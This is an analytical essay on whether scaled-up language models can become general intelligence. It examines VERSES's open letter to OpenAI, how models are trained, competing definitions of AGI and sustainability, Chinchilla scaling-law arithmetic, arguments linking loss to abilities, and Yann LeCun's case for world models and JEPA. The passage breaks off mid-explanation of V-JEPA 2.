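# Can scaled-up language models become general intelligence? The arguments over adaptability, safety and sustainability

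## What is claimed, and about which systems

In December 2023 the AI company VERSES told the board of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, that the methods behind foundation models "will not lead to AGI that is adaptable, safe or sustainable". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, loosely means a system that matches people across most cognitive tasks. A foundation model is a large neural network trained once on broad data and then put to many uses. The main kind is the large language model (LLM), which learns to predict the next piece of a text. Developers usually train LLMs further to follow instructions, reason and use tools.

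People with nothing to sell to OpenAI also defend parts of this view, though not all the same parts. They include Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks; Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning; François Chollet, who designs tests of machine reasoning; and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Meanwhile, the developers are betting heavily that more computing power will continue to bring improvements. They have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of data-centre investment, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that more than 30 governments and international bodies helped to guide.

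### The letter and its occasion

VERSES's *An Open Letter to the Board of Directors at OpenAI* gives as its reasons a lack of "generalizability, explainability and governability". The company does not define these words. In ordinary usage they mean that the models carry over poorly to unfamiliar cases, that nobody can tell why they produce a given output, and that people cannot reliably control them. Poor generalization would make a system less adaptable, and a system that nobody can explain or govern is hard to call safe. These reasons have little to do with sustainability. The support for that claim comes later in the letter, where VERSES promises agents that learn from far less data and use less energy.

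VERSES also cited Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. A student at Cambridge University asked him on 1 November 2023 whether LLMs were the right road to AGI. According to the letter, he answered that "we need another breakthrough" and that teaching a system to clone human behaviour and human text would not get there. The Decoder's *Sam Altman on AGI* quotes him more fully. Altman also said that OpenAI could and should push LLMs much further, and that the peak of what they could do was "still pretty far away". By "there" he meant a superintelligence that discovers new physics, and he asked "what do we have to do in addition to a language model". The fuller quotation supports the view that LLMs are insufficient by themselves, but not VERSES's interpretation that confidence in them as a foundation was fading.

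Altman's position has since varied. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus reports that Altman bet somebody would find a new architecture that improves on the transformer, the network design behind nearly all LLMs, as much as the transformer improved on its predecessor. Fourteen months earlier, Altman had claimed that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. Marcus reads the bet as a concession, though one can expect a better architecture without thinking that the current one must fail.

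VERSES ran the letter as a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times*, according to its own *The Science and Standards Behind the Breakthrough*. It also put up a billboard outside OpenAI's headquarters that read "Got AGI?", as DailyAI reported in *VERSES claims AGI breakthrough in open letter to OpenAI* (2023). The letter invoked a clause of OpenAI's Charter under which OpenAI would stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. VERSES thought it qualified because of a claimed internal breakthrough in active inference, a theory of its chief scientist Karl Friston in which an agent acts and learns so as to keep its observations close to what it expects. In *Claiming 'significant breakthrough,' AI company seeks support from OpenAI*, Wright (2023) noted that the claim came with few technical details.

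The company was publicly traded and expected to build the breakthrough into its product, Genius. VERSES (2023), a press release issued the same day as the letter, says the company's agents "may soon be able to" match leading deep-learning systems, whereas the letter says they are already "matching and often surpassing" those systems. The letter also calls active inference complementary to LLMs, which is odd if LLMs are a dead end. These inconsistencies and the company's commercial interest are reasons to discount its account of its own remedy. Whether its complaint about LLMs is right is a separate question, which depends on what an LLM now is.

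### How developers make and run a current system

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the compute. The developer cuts text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and runs long stretches of them through the network. At every position the network assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The training algorithm then adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, so that the token which really came next gets a higher probability. Training pushes down the average penalty

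$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $N$ is the number of tokens and $p$ is the probability that the network gave. Researchers call this quantity log-perplexity or cross-entropy loss. Suppose the text runs "I like to eat bread". If the network gave "bread" a probability of one half, the penalty at that position is 0.69; if it gave one in a hundred, the penalty is 4.6.

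Most companies publish little about their training runs, but *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents six models from start to finish. The largest has 375 billion weights, of which about 23 billion are active for any one token. The team pretrained it on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual data. About 10 trillion tokens of the team's pretraining text are synthetic, meaning that software produced them for the purpose. In a stage it calls mid-training, the team then trained the model on a further 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text and increased the amount of text it can take in at once from 8,000 tokens to 512,000.

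Many models are no longer trained on text alone. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images, but no video or audio.

A model that has only been pretrained continues text, so it may follow a question with another question. Instruction tuning trains it to answer. The developer assembles demonstrations, which are requests followed by good responses, and trains the model on them with the same next-token objective as in pretraining.

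Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by rewarding its outputs rather than having it imitate examples. Bengio and colleagues distinguish two kinds. In RL from human feedback, people choose the outputs they prefer; typically a second model learns to predict those choices, and training shifts the LLM towards outputs that the second model scores highly. In RL with verifiable rewards, the result can be checked, as with a mathematical answer or a program that must pass tests. The K2 Team trained a separate copy of its largest model in each of five areas: search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while declining what the model cannot answer. Each copy worked in a sandbox, with a search engine or with a simulated user. A verifier scored the outcome, and training favoured whatever had succeeded. The team then merged the five sets of weights into one model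 and finished by training it on demonstrations, so the order of the stages is not fixed.

Altman's phrase about cloning human text describes pretraining and instruction tuning well, but it poorly describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains a model on whether its attempts worked, even if no human has ever written the solution.

A trained model also uses compute to produce each answer, called inference compute. Developers now train models to write a chain of thought, intermediate reasoning text that precedes the answer. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference with a riddle about a thing that is dark in the morning, lives up high until ground and sits dry until drowned. A model that replied at once answered "sugar cube", while one that first listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and compared each with the clues, chose the coffee bean. "Scaling" therefore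 now covers increasing the compute used for each answer, as well as the data, weights and compute used in training.

The last component is the harness, the software around the model that gives it memory, a browser or a computer to operate, and repeated attempts at a task. The industry uses the word "agent" for a model in a harness that plans and acts towards a goal. ChatGPT is one or more models in a harness, and a system's test score may depend heavily on its harness. Using a model does not normally change its weights. The model can pick up a task from its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning, but the developer has to train it again to change the network itself.

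Much of this came after VERSES wrote its letter about GPT-4, LLaMA, Bard and the Claude of 2023. According to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), reinforcement learning from human feedback was already in use when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. OpenAI's o1, which showed what long, trained reasoning could add, came out in December 2024, and by mid-2026 developers were judging their flagship models mainly on long tasks with tools.

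### Three claims of different strength

"LLMs will not lead to AGI" can mean any of the following:

- Pretraining on text alone will not reach AGI.
- The whole present recipe will not reach it, even with images, RL, long reasoning, tools and a harness.
- No deep neural network will reach it by itself, whatever its design and training.

IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* (November 2026) reports an interview in which LeCun said that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. He also doubts the rest of the recipe, but he rejects the claim about all deep networks. He took Altman's Cambridge remark to mean that scaling LLMs brings diminishing returns, and The Decoder noted that he still saw deep learning as the foundation, with other architectures and training goals. Marcus interpreted the same remark as "Deep learning is hitting a wall", arguing that such networks sometimes generalize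 but never reliably. VERSES is closer to Marcus, with a heading in its letter that reads "Deep learning is not enough."

Some positions fall in between. In *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)*, Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) treat the current approach as incomplete and propose extending it. They call current LLMs' understanding superficial and brittle, and say the models lack a body, a link from symbols to real objects, a grasp of cause and effect, and adequate memory. They then survey ways of building all four into LLMs.

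One result can affect these claims differently. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 Google's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level. If the claims were about solving olympiad problems instead of reaching AGI, this result would refute the claim that no deep network can do it and the claim that the present recipe cannot. It would not refute the text-only claim, because these were reasoning systems that had training beyond text prediction and used a lot of compute on each answer. If a network of LeCun's preferred design mastered something at which every LLM fails, that would refute only the claim about all deep networks, and it would strengthen the case against the present recipe.

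Much of the public dispute comes from switching between these claims. Enthusiasts cite a reasoning model's success as proof that a critic of text pretraining was wrong. When the entire approach doesn't stall as predicted, critics fall back on saying that text was never going to be enough. The text-only claim may well be true, but critics risk little by making it now that leading developers no longer rely on text pretraining alone. The dispute in 2026 is over the whole recipe.

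### What would count as AGI

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is a test of output. It does not matter how the system came by its skills or how much training they cost. (OpenAI now lays less stress on the idea: heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes principles that Altman published in 2026 as concerned more with the present and less with a future AGI.)

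Chollet rejects output as a measure of intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what its makers built into it and how much practice it has had. With enough data, a developer can make a system skilled at any one task, so skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence. Stronger evidence comes from how the system handles tasks that neither it nor its makers prepared for. An AGI in this sense would learn unfamiliar tasks about as efficiently as a person.

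Forecasting surveys need a threshold that all respondents will interpret the same way. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which polls experts and practised forecasters, used a demanding one. A system had to be better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

A system could outperform people, unsupervised, at jobs that make up 60% of the value of all paid work, yet draft patents worse than a good patent attorney and need thousands of worked examples to learn a card game that a child picks up in ten minutes. It would be an AGI by the definition in OpenAI's Charter, but it would fail the survey definition because of the patents and Chollet's because of the card game. The survey definition is less strict than the Charter in one respect, because it excludes manual work, which the Charter does not. Bengio and colleagues found that AI systems could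 not yet work with robots well enough to do basic housework. A purely digital system might therefore meet the survey definition but not the Charter's, depending on how much of the economy's value one assigns to manual work.

Money has depended on what counts as AGI. The programmer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog the 2025 terms between OpenAI and Microsoft. Some of Microsoft's exclusive rights lasted until AGI was reached, and an independent panel of experts had to verify any declaration by OpenAI that this had happened. By April 2026 Willison was calling the clause deceased.

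VERSES's use of "adaptable" is closest to Chollet's definition. A reader who uses OpenAI's definition can accept everything VERSES says about poor generalization and still expect LLMs to become AGI, if training covers enough of the economy's work in advance.

### Three meanings of "sustainable"

Sustainability sometimes refers to whether developers can keep finding more data, chips and electricity for each new generation of models. Bengio and colleagues list shortages of data or energy among the factors that could slow progress before 2030. The 10 trillion synthetic tokens in the K2 Team's corpus are one response to the limited supply of good human-written text.

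In the environmental sense, sustainability means whether the world can bear the industry's electricity use, water use and emissions. Unlike a shortage of inputs, which is a problem for the developer, this burden falls largely on other people, and plentiful inputs can make it worse.

Sustainability also has a commercial sense, which is whether revenue from these systems will ever cover their costs. Anthropic's stock market listing drew public attention to that worry. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* describes fears of a bubble, doubts that the company will earn enough revenue to meet its debts, and the possibility that its bonds could be rated junk.

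Whether LLMs are sustainable in one sense doesn't settle whether they are in the others. A developer can have ample power and data and still go bankrupt, or be very profitable while burning a great deal of gas. Cheaper computation per answer improves a developer's finances, but total electricity use still rises if customers respond by asking for many more answers. VERSES's letter, which refers to less data and better energy efficiency, concerns inputs and perhaps the environment. It contains no argument that selling LLMs will be unprofitable.

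## The case that scaling leads to general intelligence

People who expect scaled-up LLMs to become AGI mostly rely on four claims. First, a model's prediction errors shrink by a predictable amount as developers add compute. Second, to predict text very well, a model has to represent whatever produced the text. Third, as the errors shrink, the model gains abilities that nobody programmed into it. Fourth, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning turn those abilities into useful work. If all four are right, building AGI mainly takes good engineering and money for larger training runs, and doesn't first require a new theory of the mind.

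### The bitter lesson

Part of the case is historical and predates most of the evidence from LLMs. Sutton (2019) argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation had outperformed methods built on human knowledge of a subject. He attributes this to the falling cost of computation. Researchers do best by building in expert knowledge when the available compute is fixed, as it seems to be during a single project. But compute grows enormously over a somewhat longer period, and the built-in knowledge tends to make the added compute harder to use.

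The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. The same happened in Go about 20 years later, when programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and phonemes, and deep learning later did better with even less of that knowledge. Sutton concluded that researchers should stop building in their own ideas about space, objects or other minds, and build in only methods that can discover such things. He thought search and learning were the two kinds of method that could scale without limit.

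LLMs look like another instance of Sutton's lesson, since they acquire grammar, facts and some reasoning from one simple objective. But the lesson is a reason to bet on methods that scale over methods that don't, and it doesn't show that any particular scalable method will reach general intelligence. His examples are all successes, so they are little evidence of how often scaling up a general method has failed. Sutton also wanted agents that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". That could be an argument against training on human text, and he later made it himself.

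### How loss falls with scale

Sutton put no number on how much improvement a given amount of compute buys. Jared Kaplan and colleagues did so for language models in 2020, and Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, produced the best-known version. They trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. (Nearly all of a network's parameters are its weights.) They then fitted this equation to the results:

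$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

- $L$ is the loss, the average penalty for failing to predict the next token.
- $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens.
- $E$ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would suffer, because earlier words do not fully determine later ones. Many foods can follow "I like to eat".
- $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the extra loss that comes from the network's limited size, and $B/D^{\beta}$ the extra loss from its limited training.
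- $A$ and $B$ set how large those two penalties are, while $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how fast they shrink.

The fit gave $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$.

Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes roughly $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more data. Kaplan's group had advised putting most of any increase in compute into model size. With ten times the compute, they recommended making the model 5.5 times larger and using 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They attributed part of the disagreement to the way Kaplan's group had estimated the results of short training runs from measurements taken partway through longer ones, which made training on less data look worse than it is.

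To test their advice, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model four times its size, and beat it across a wide range of tasks. The result was a success for prediction from small experiments, since none of the fitted models had more than about 16 billion parameters. It also showed that extrapolation can mislead, because the field had spent two years building models that were too big for their data.

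Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that it is optimal only for minimizing training loss on a fixed training budget. Developers now often train a smaller model for much longer because it is cheaper to run. The K2 Team's largest model was pretrained on about 40 tokens per parameter, or more than 650 for each parameter active at any one time.

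### What a hundred times the compute buys

Take Chinchilla and multiply both its size and its data by ten, which costs 100 times the compute. Then do it again. The constants from the paper give these losses:

| Parameters | Tokens | Floor $E$ | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.69 | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
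| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 1.69 | 0.017 | 0.045 | 1.75 |

A loss of 1.94 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 6.9 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 1.81 to choosing among 6.1. A hundredfold increase in compute reduces the loss by about 6%, and the next hundredfold increase reduces it by only half as much. Critics consider this strong evidence against scaling. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite Kaplan's and Hoffmann's results as evidence that scaling yields "diminishing returns at prohibitive costs".

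Proponents focus on the loss above the floor, since no predictor could remove the rest. It falls from 0.247 to 0.124, so the first hundredfold increase halves it and the second halves it again. Nothing in the equation makes the halving stop. Better data and network designs can also improve the constants, and Hoffmann and colleagues urged researchers to look for methods with larger exponents.

Both sides have the arithmetic right, but they disagree about how much a small reduction in loss matters, which the equation does not measure.

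The height of the floor is also uncertain. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published graph and refitted the equation. One of Hoffmann's lead authors confirmed that the original fitting software had stopped too early, and rounding in the published constants made the fit worse. The original margins of error were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. The original constants also implied that Chinchilla should have been trained on about 70 tokens per parameter instead of 20, and the corrected constants remove this contradiction.

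With the new constants ($E = 1.82$, $A = 482$, $B = 2085$, $\alpha = 0.35$, $\beta = 0.37$), the same hundredfold increase lowers the loss from 1.97 to 1.89. The new floor is 0.12 higher than the old one. Correcting the curve fit can therefore change the estimate of how much further the loss can fall by about as much as the hundredfold increase lowers the loss under the original constants.

The form of the equation is also open to revision. *Skaling* (2026) compares Hoffmann's equation with a modified one. In one test far outside the fitted range, the modified equation had about a sixth of the error of Hoffmann's, while in another it did only slightly better. Researchers have good evidence that loss declines smoothly with scale, but weaker evidence that any exact formula holds many orders of magnitude beyond the fitted range.

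### Prediction as compression

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, offered a reason why a lower loss should make a system more intelligent in a post that OpenAI published in November 2026. He described pretraining as training a "compressor" on a very large amount of data, and treated compression and prediction as equivalent.

The equivalence comes from information theory. Anyone with a good predictor can shorten a text by giving short codes to likely tokens and long codes to unlikely ones. A token with probability $p$ needs about $-\log_2 p$ bits: one bit if the predictor gave it a probability of one half, and 6.6 bits if it gave one in a hundred. Averaged over a text, this is the loss in different units. At a loss of 1.94, a trillion tokens compress to about 350 gigabytes, and at 1.81 to about 327. (This leaves out the space that the model itself takes up.)

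The argument that compression leads to understanding is that the training data contain far more cases than a network can store, so training should favour networks that have found the underlying rules. Suppose the data include millions of invoices. Memorizing them wouldn't help a model with a new one, but if it learns to add, it can predict the total on any invoice from the lines above. Likewise, a good way to predict the next move in the record of a chess game is to keep track of the board.

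The invoices also show why a small change in loss might matter. Suppose one token in 10,000 is a digit of a total. A model that can predict only that a digit comes next gives each digit a one in ten chance, for a penalty of 2.3. Learning to add cuts that penalty to nearly zero but reduces the average loss by only about 0.00023. Near the floor, where a model has already learned the easy regularities, much of the remaining improvement could come from skills like this, so Pachocki expects smaller reductions in loss to bring larger leaps in intelligence.

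However, a model could gain the same 0.00023 by getting slightly better at placing commas. The compression argument gives a reason why training would reward modeling the process behind the data, but a language model might instead learn a large collection of shortcuts that work on most of the data. The argument also covers only processes that leave enough traces in the data to recover. I think it makes the proponents' view plausible, but it can't replace tests of what the models have learned.

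### The abilities that Pachocki ties to loss

Pachocki's evidence is the record of OpenAI's own models. He reports their loss, as log-perplexity, on a fixed set of text that OpenAI kept out of training:

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Ability that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | not given | Writing coherent paragraphs |
| GPT-3 | not given | Learning a task from a few examples in the prompt |
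| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | Productive use of chain of thought |
| 2026 models | below 0.8 | "Transformative" abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| One of these models | about 0.76 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | Further transformative abilities, of unknown kind |

These figures are not comparable with the 1.94 in the worked example, because the test text comes from OpenAI's codebase and code is more predictable than prose. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that loss on this test has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

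Pachocki credits most of that acceleration to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation, but he thinks automation could soon matter much more. After OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics one after another, he wrote that pretraining research could see a similar rapid series of advances as early as 2027. Better models would then find ways to train better models, and progress would depend less on buying more compute. This prospect worries him, and he proposes that developers agree not to train models below certain levels of loss until they can monitor the resulting systems.

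He acknowledges the measure's weaknesses. Developers use different test sets, loss does not correspond directly to any task people care about, and nobody knows how low it can go. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Google DeepMind researchers also say a low score does not prove accuracy. A model that predicts human writing well will also predict the mistakes in it.

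### How RL and inference compute draw abilities out

In Pachocki's account, everything after pretraining "elicits" latent abilities that the pretrained model already has. Pretraining and RL might fit together this way because RL can only reinforce something that the model sometimes does. If a model solves a certain kind of problem once in a million attempts, a thousand attempts have only about one chance in a thousand of producing a success, so RL usually has nothing to reward. If better pretraining raises the success rate to one in a hundred, a thousand attempts produce about ten successes, and RL can make whatever led to them more common. Developers scale RL by giving the model more problems, more attempts and longer tasks.

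Inference compute helps in two main ways. A longer chain of thought lets a model work in stages, check a result and go back. A developer can also run many attempts and keep the best. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, 50 independent attempts have a 92% chance of including at least one success. Running many attempts is only useful if something can pick out the right answer. A test suite can do this for a program, but no such check exists for a business plan. Attempts by one model are also not really independent, since a model that misreads a problem will often misread it every time.

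These methods have made a large difference. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi points out that loss changed little in the OpenAI figures between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining and from the shift to reasoning models. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model that disappointed many people. According to Transformer's 2025 news article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of the research organization Epoch AI believes that OpenAI judged GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 then used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5.

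This history supports the broad scaling view, because developers found another way to turn compute into ability when pretraining had slowed. It fits less well with Pachocki's claim that loss largely describes what models can do. He could reply that the new abilities were already latent in GPT-4, but that explains nothing if every ability found later is counted as latent. A fair test would apply the newest RL methods to a base model at the level of GPT-3.5 and see whether they fail.

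There is also a limit on how quickly RL can keep growing. A developer that raises RL from 1% to 50% of its training compute gets a fiftyfold increase without a larger budget, but only once. After that, RL can grow only about as fast as the budget.

### Missing abilities as engineering gaps

Current systems still lack some human abilities, such as lasting memory of what they learn on the job. Proponents think engineers can fill these gaps with more varied data, other kinds of training, or tools. They can point out that early language models could not hold a conversation or reason in steps, and that later ones could do both without anyone having designed a module for either.

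That record supports the view only up to a point, because the abilities models have already acquired may have been the easier ones. Proponents would make a stronger claim if they said in advance what would count against it, such as a type of task on which the failure rate stays flat while developers greatly increase pretraining, RL and inference compute.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus attributes much of the recent advance to code interpreters, verification and harnesses rather than to larger models. He sees this as support for systems that combine neural networks with symbolic software. If he is right, there is less reason to expect that another trillion dollars of compute will extend the trend. This does much less to weaken the claim that the current approach as a whole can reach AGI, because that approach includes tools and harnesses.

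Liao and colleagues try to prove that a single model is the wrong design and that a team of specialized agents learns from far less data. In their proof, the single model's error shrinks extremely slowly with more data because the model has to cover every dimension of its input. With 1,000 dimensions, ten times the data would cut the error by about 0.2%. But they assume that the single model exploits no structure in the data and that the system sends each task to the right agent almost without error. In Hoffmann's fit, ten times the data cuts the data penalty by nearly half. The two quantities differ, but the contrast suggests that the proof describes a much worse learner than an LLM. The agents in the team could also be LLMs.

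### From loss to abilities

The weakest step in the case is from loss to abilities. Developers can use a scaling law to predict roughly what loss a training run will reach, but not whether the model will be able to prove theorems. Pachocki concedes that it was not clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which level. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by thezvi, says more strongly that nobody on Earth predicted it.

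An older dispute concerned whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow. Jason Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On some tasks, scores stayed near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rose steeply. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps often came from how the tasks were scored. When they gave partial credit on arithmetic problems, for instance, scores rose smoothly with model size.

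Consider a task whose answer is ten tokens long, where the scorer gives credit only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability $p^{10}$:

| Accuracy per token | Whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

Steady progress on single tokens looks like a sudden breakthrough when whole answers are scored. This gave Schaeffer's group a good explanation for many of the jumps and a reason to doubt that anything abrupt happens inside the network. But people who use a model usually need the whole answer. A program that is 90% correct, for example, may not run at all. And a smooth curve helps forecast an ability only if somebody has already thought to test smaller models for it.

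In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (November 2026), Ivanov examined how closely loss and ability go together in 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured each base model's loss on text from after its training, and fitted a line to predict the finished model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Loss and release date together accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. The result hardly changed whether he measured loss on code, web text or other material, which partly answers the complaint that OpenAI's test uses only code.

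Among models with the same loss, the index still rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of the pace of progress would have continued without any improvement in prediction. Release date is a proxy for everything else that changed over those 18 months, including RL, inference compute and the choice of training data. Ivanov cautions that the result may not apply to the leading closed models. The 90% figure also does not show that lower loss caused the higher scores, because a developer that gets better at pretraining is probably getting better at everything else too. To isolate the effect of loss, a developer could give base models with different losses the same later training and compare what they can do.

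## The case that text cannot teach how the world works

Pachocki's argument from compression covers only processes that leave enough traces in the training data. LeCun thinks the physical world leaves too few traces in text. People write that a glass fell off a table and broke, but rarely that it sped up on the way down or that the table stayed where it was, because readers have known such things since infancy. If he is right, more text won't teach a model how the physical world works, however well the model predicts that text.

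LeCun set out this argument, and a design to replace LLMs, in his 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. He left Meta in November 2025 after 12 years and founded AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence) to pursue the design.

### What LeCun thinks LLMs lack

LeCun calls language a serialized version of our thoughts, whereas the real world is continuous, noisy and high-dimensional. According to InformatiqueNews' *AMI Labs mise sur les World Models*, he bases this conviction on the observation that an 18-month-old understands gravity, cause and effect, and the persistence of hidden objects well before mastering language.

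He also objects to generating data piece by piece. An LLM can assign a probability to every possible next token because there are only tens or hundreds of thousands of them, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. Even a small colour frame of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers. Most of the detail is also unpredictable, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. If a ball is equally likely to roll left or right, a network that must output one picture and is trained to minimise squared error does best by drawing a faint ball in both places.

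At a summit in India in February 2026, LeCun said that researchers should abandon generative approaches for real-world understanding because they "fail for continuous, noisy data" (Hindustan Times, *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*). "Fail" is too strong, because modern video generators avoid blur by sampling one possible future, and the results can look convincing. It is less clear whether a model that spends its capacity on visual details, such as realistic leaves, also predicts what a robot needs to know. LeCun separately argues that an LLM's errors multiply as its output gets longer.

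LeCun's remaining complaint is that LLMs cannot predict the consequences of possible actions, as an agent must. In his 2022 design, a perception module estimates the current state of the world, and a world model predicts how that state would change under each candidate action. A cost module scores the predicted outcomes, and an actor searches for the actions with the lowest cost. LeCun says this structure would make the system controllable as well as capable.

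LeCun's claim is hard to accept for LLMs in general, because a coding agent that deletes a function can often predict which tests will break. He grants that LLMs are strong in code, mathematics and law, where language supports reasoning. His claim is more plausible for physical actions, since text contains few records of what would have happened if, for example, someone had gripped a cup a centimetre lower.

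### Counting bytes

LeCun's best-known argument compares the data that an LLM and a child receive. Take 20 trillion tokens of training text at 3 bytes each, which is about 60 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry 2 megabytes a second, the child has received

$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2 \text{ MB} \approx 115 \text{ terabytes}$$

through the eyes alone. At the Indian summit LeCun put both quantities at roughly $10^{14}$ bytes, or 100 terabytes, and said that people upload as much to YouTube in about 30 minutes. In July 2026 he argued in Paris that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online, as Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports.

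In this calculation, the child receives less than twice as much data as the text corpus contains, so a somewhat larger corpus or a lower estimate for the optic nerve would reverse the result. The YouTube comparison is stronger because it doesn't depend on assumptions about the eye, and there is far more video than text.

Visual data are also highly redundant, because each moment looks much like the one before. 16,000 hours of video would take up 36 terabytes at the 5 megabits a second of an ordinary high-definition stream. A model with Chinchilla's loss could also compress 20 trillion tokens of text to about 7 terabytes, so redundancy alone doesn't put text ahead. But many of the bytes in a video stream still encode details such as the texture of carpets. LeCun's own architecture is designed to discard such detail, so by his account a large part of the child's 115 terabytes teaches nothing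 about how the world works. He could reply that redundancy helps a learner, since one can only learn to predict what is predictable. That is true, but it makes the number of bytes a poor measure of how much there is to learn.

People blind from birth complicate this comparison because they reason normally and understand space, objects and causes despite receiving none of these 115 terabytes. Their example suggests that acting on the world may matter more than the amount of visual input. It doesn't show that text is enough, because they still have touch, hearing and a body that moves.

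LeCun's former group at Meta has run something close to a test of the volume argument. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a model on more than a million hours of internet video, over 60 times as many hours as a four-year-old has been awake. The model did not acquire a four-year-old's grasp of the world. The comparison with a child isn't exact, because the video had low resolution and the model could not choose where to look or what to touch. Still, a shortage of visual data cannot fully explain what machines lack.

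The argument also applies less and less to the systems in use. Anthropic lists more than a billion images in the training data for Claude Opus 5, or about 17 for every second of the child's waking life. Photographs can show a cup on a table and a cup in pieces but not the fall in between, but Google also trains its Gemini models on video. LeCun's case against these systems therefore has to rest on how they learn from images and video, rather than on a lack of them.

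### How a JEPA works

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A JEPA also learns by predicting missing data, but it predicts a summary of the missing part instead of the part itself. In V-JEPA 2, one step of training goes like this:

1. The training software cuts a video into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, each two frames long, and hides some of them.
2. A neural network called the encoder turns the visible blocks into vectors, which are lists of numbers.
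3. A second network, the predictor, takes those vectors and markers for the positions of the hidden blocks. It predicts a vector for each hidden block.
4. A second copy of the encoder processes the complete video and produces the target vectors.
5. The training algorithm adjusts the first encoder and the predictor to bring the predictions closer to the targets.

The quantity that training pushes down is

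$$\lVert P(m, E(x)) - \bar{E}(y) \rVert_1$$

where $x$ is the visible part of the video, $y$ the complete video, $m$ the position markers, $E$ the encoder, $\bar{E}$ its second copy and $P$ the predictor. The bars mean that one adds up the absolute differences, here only for the hidden blocks.

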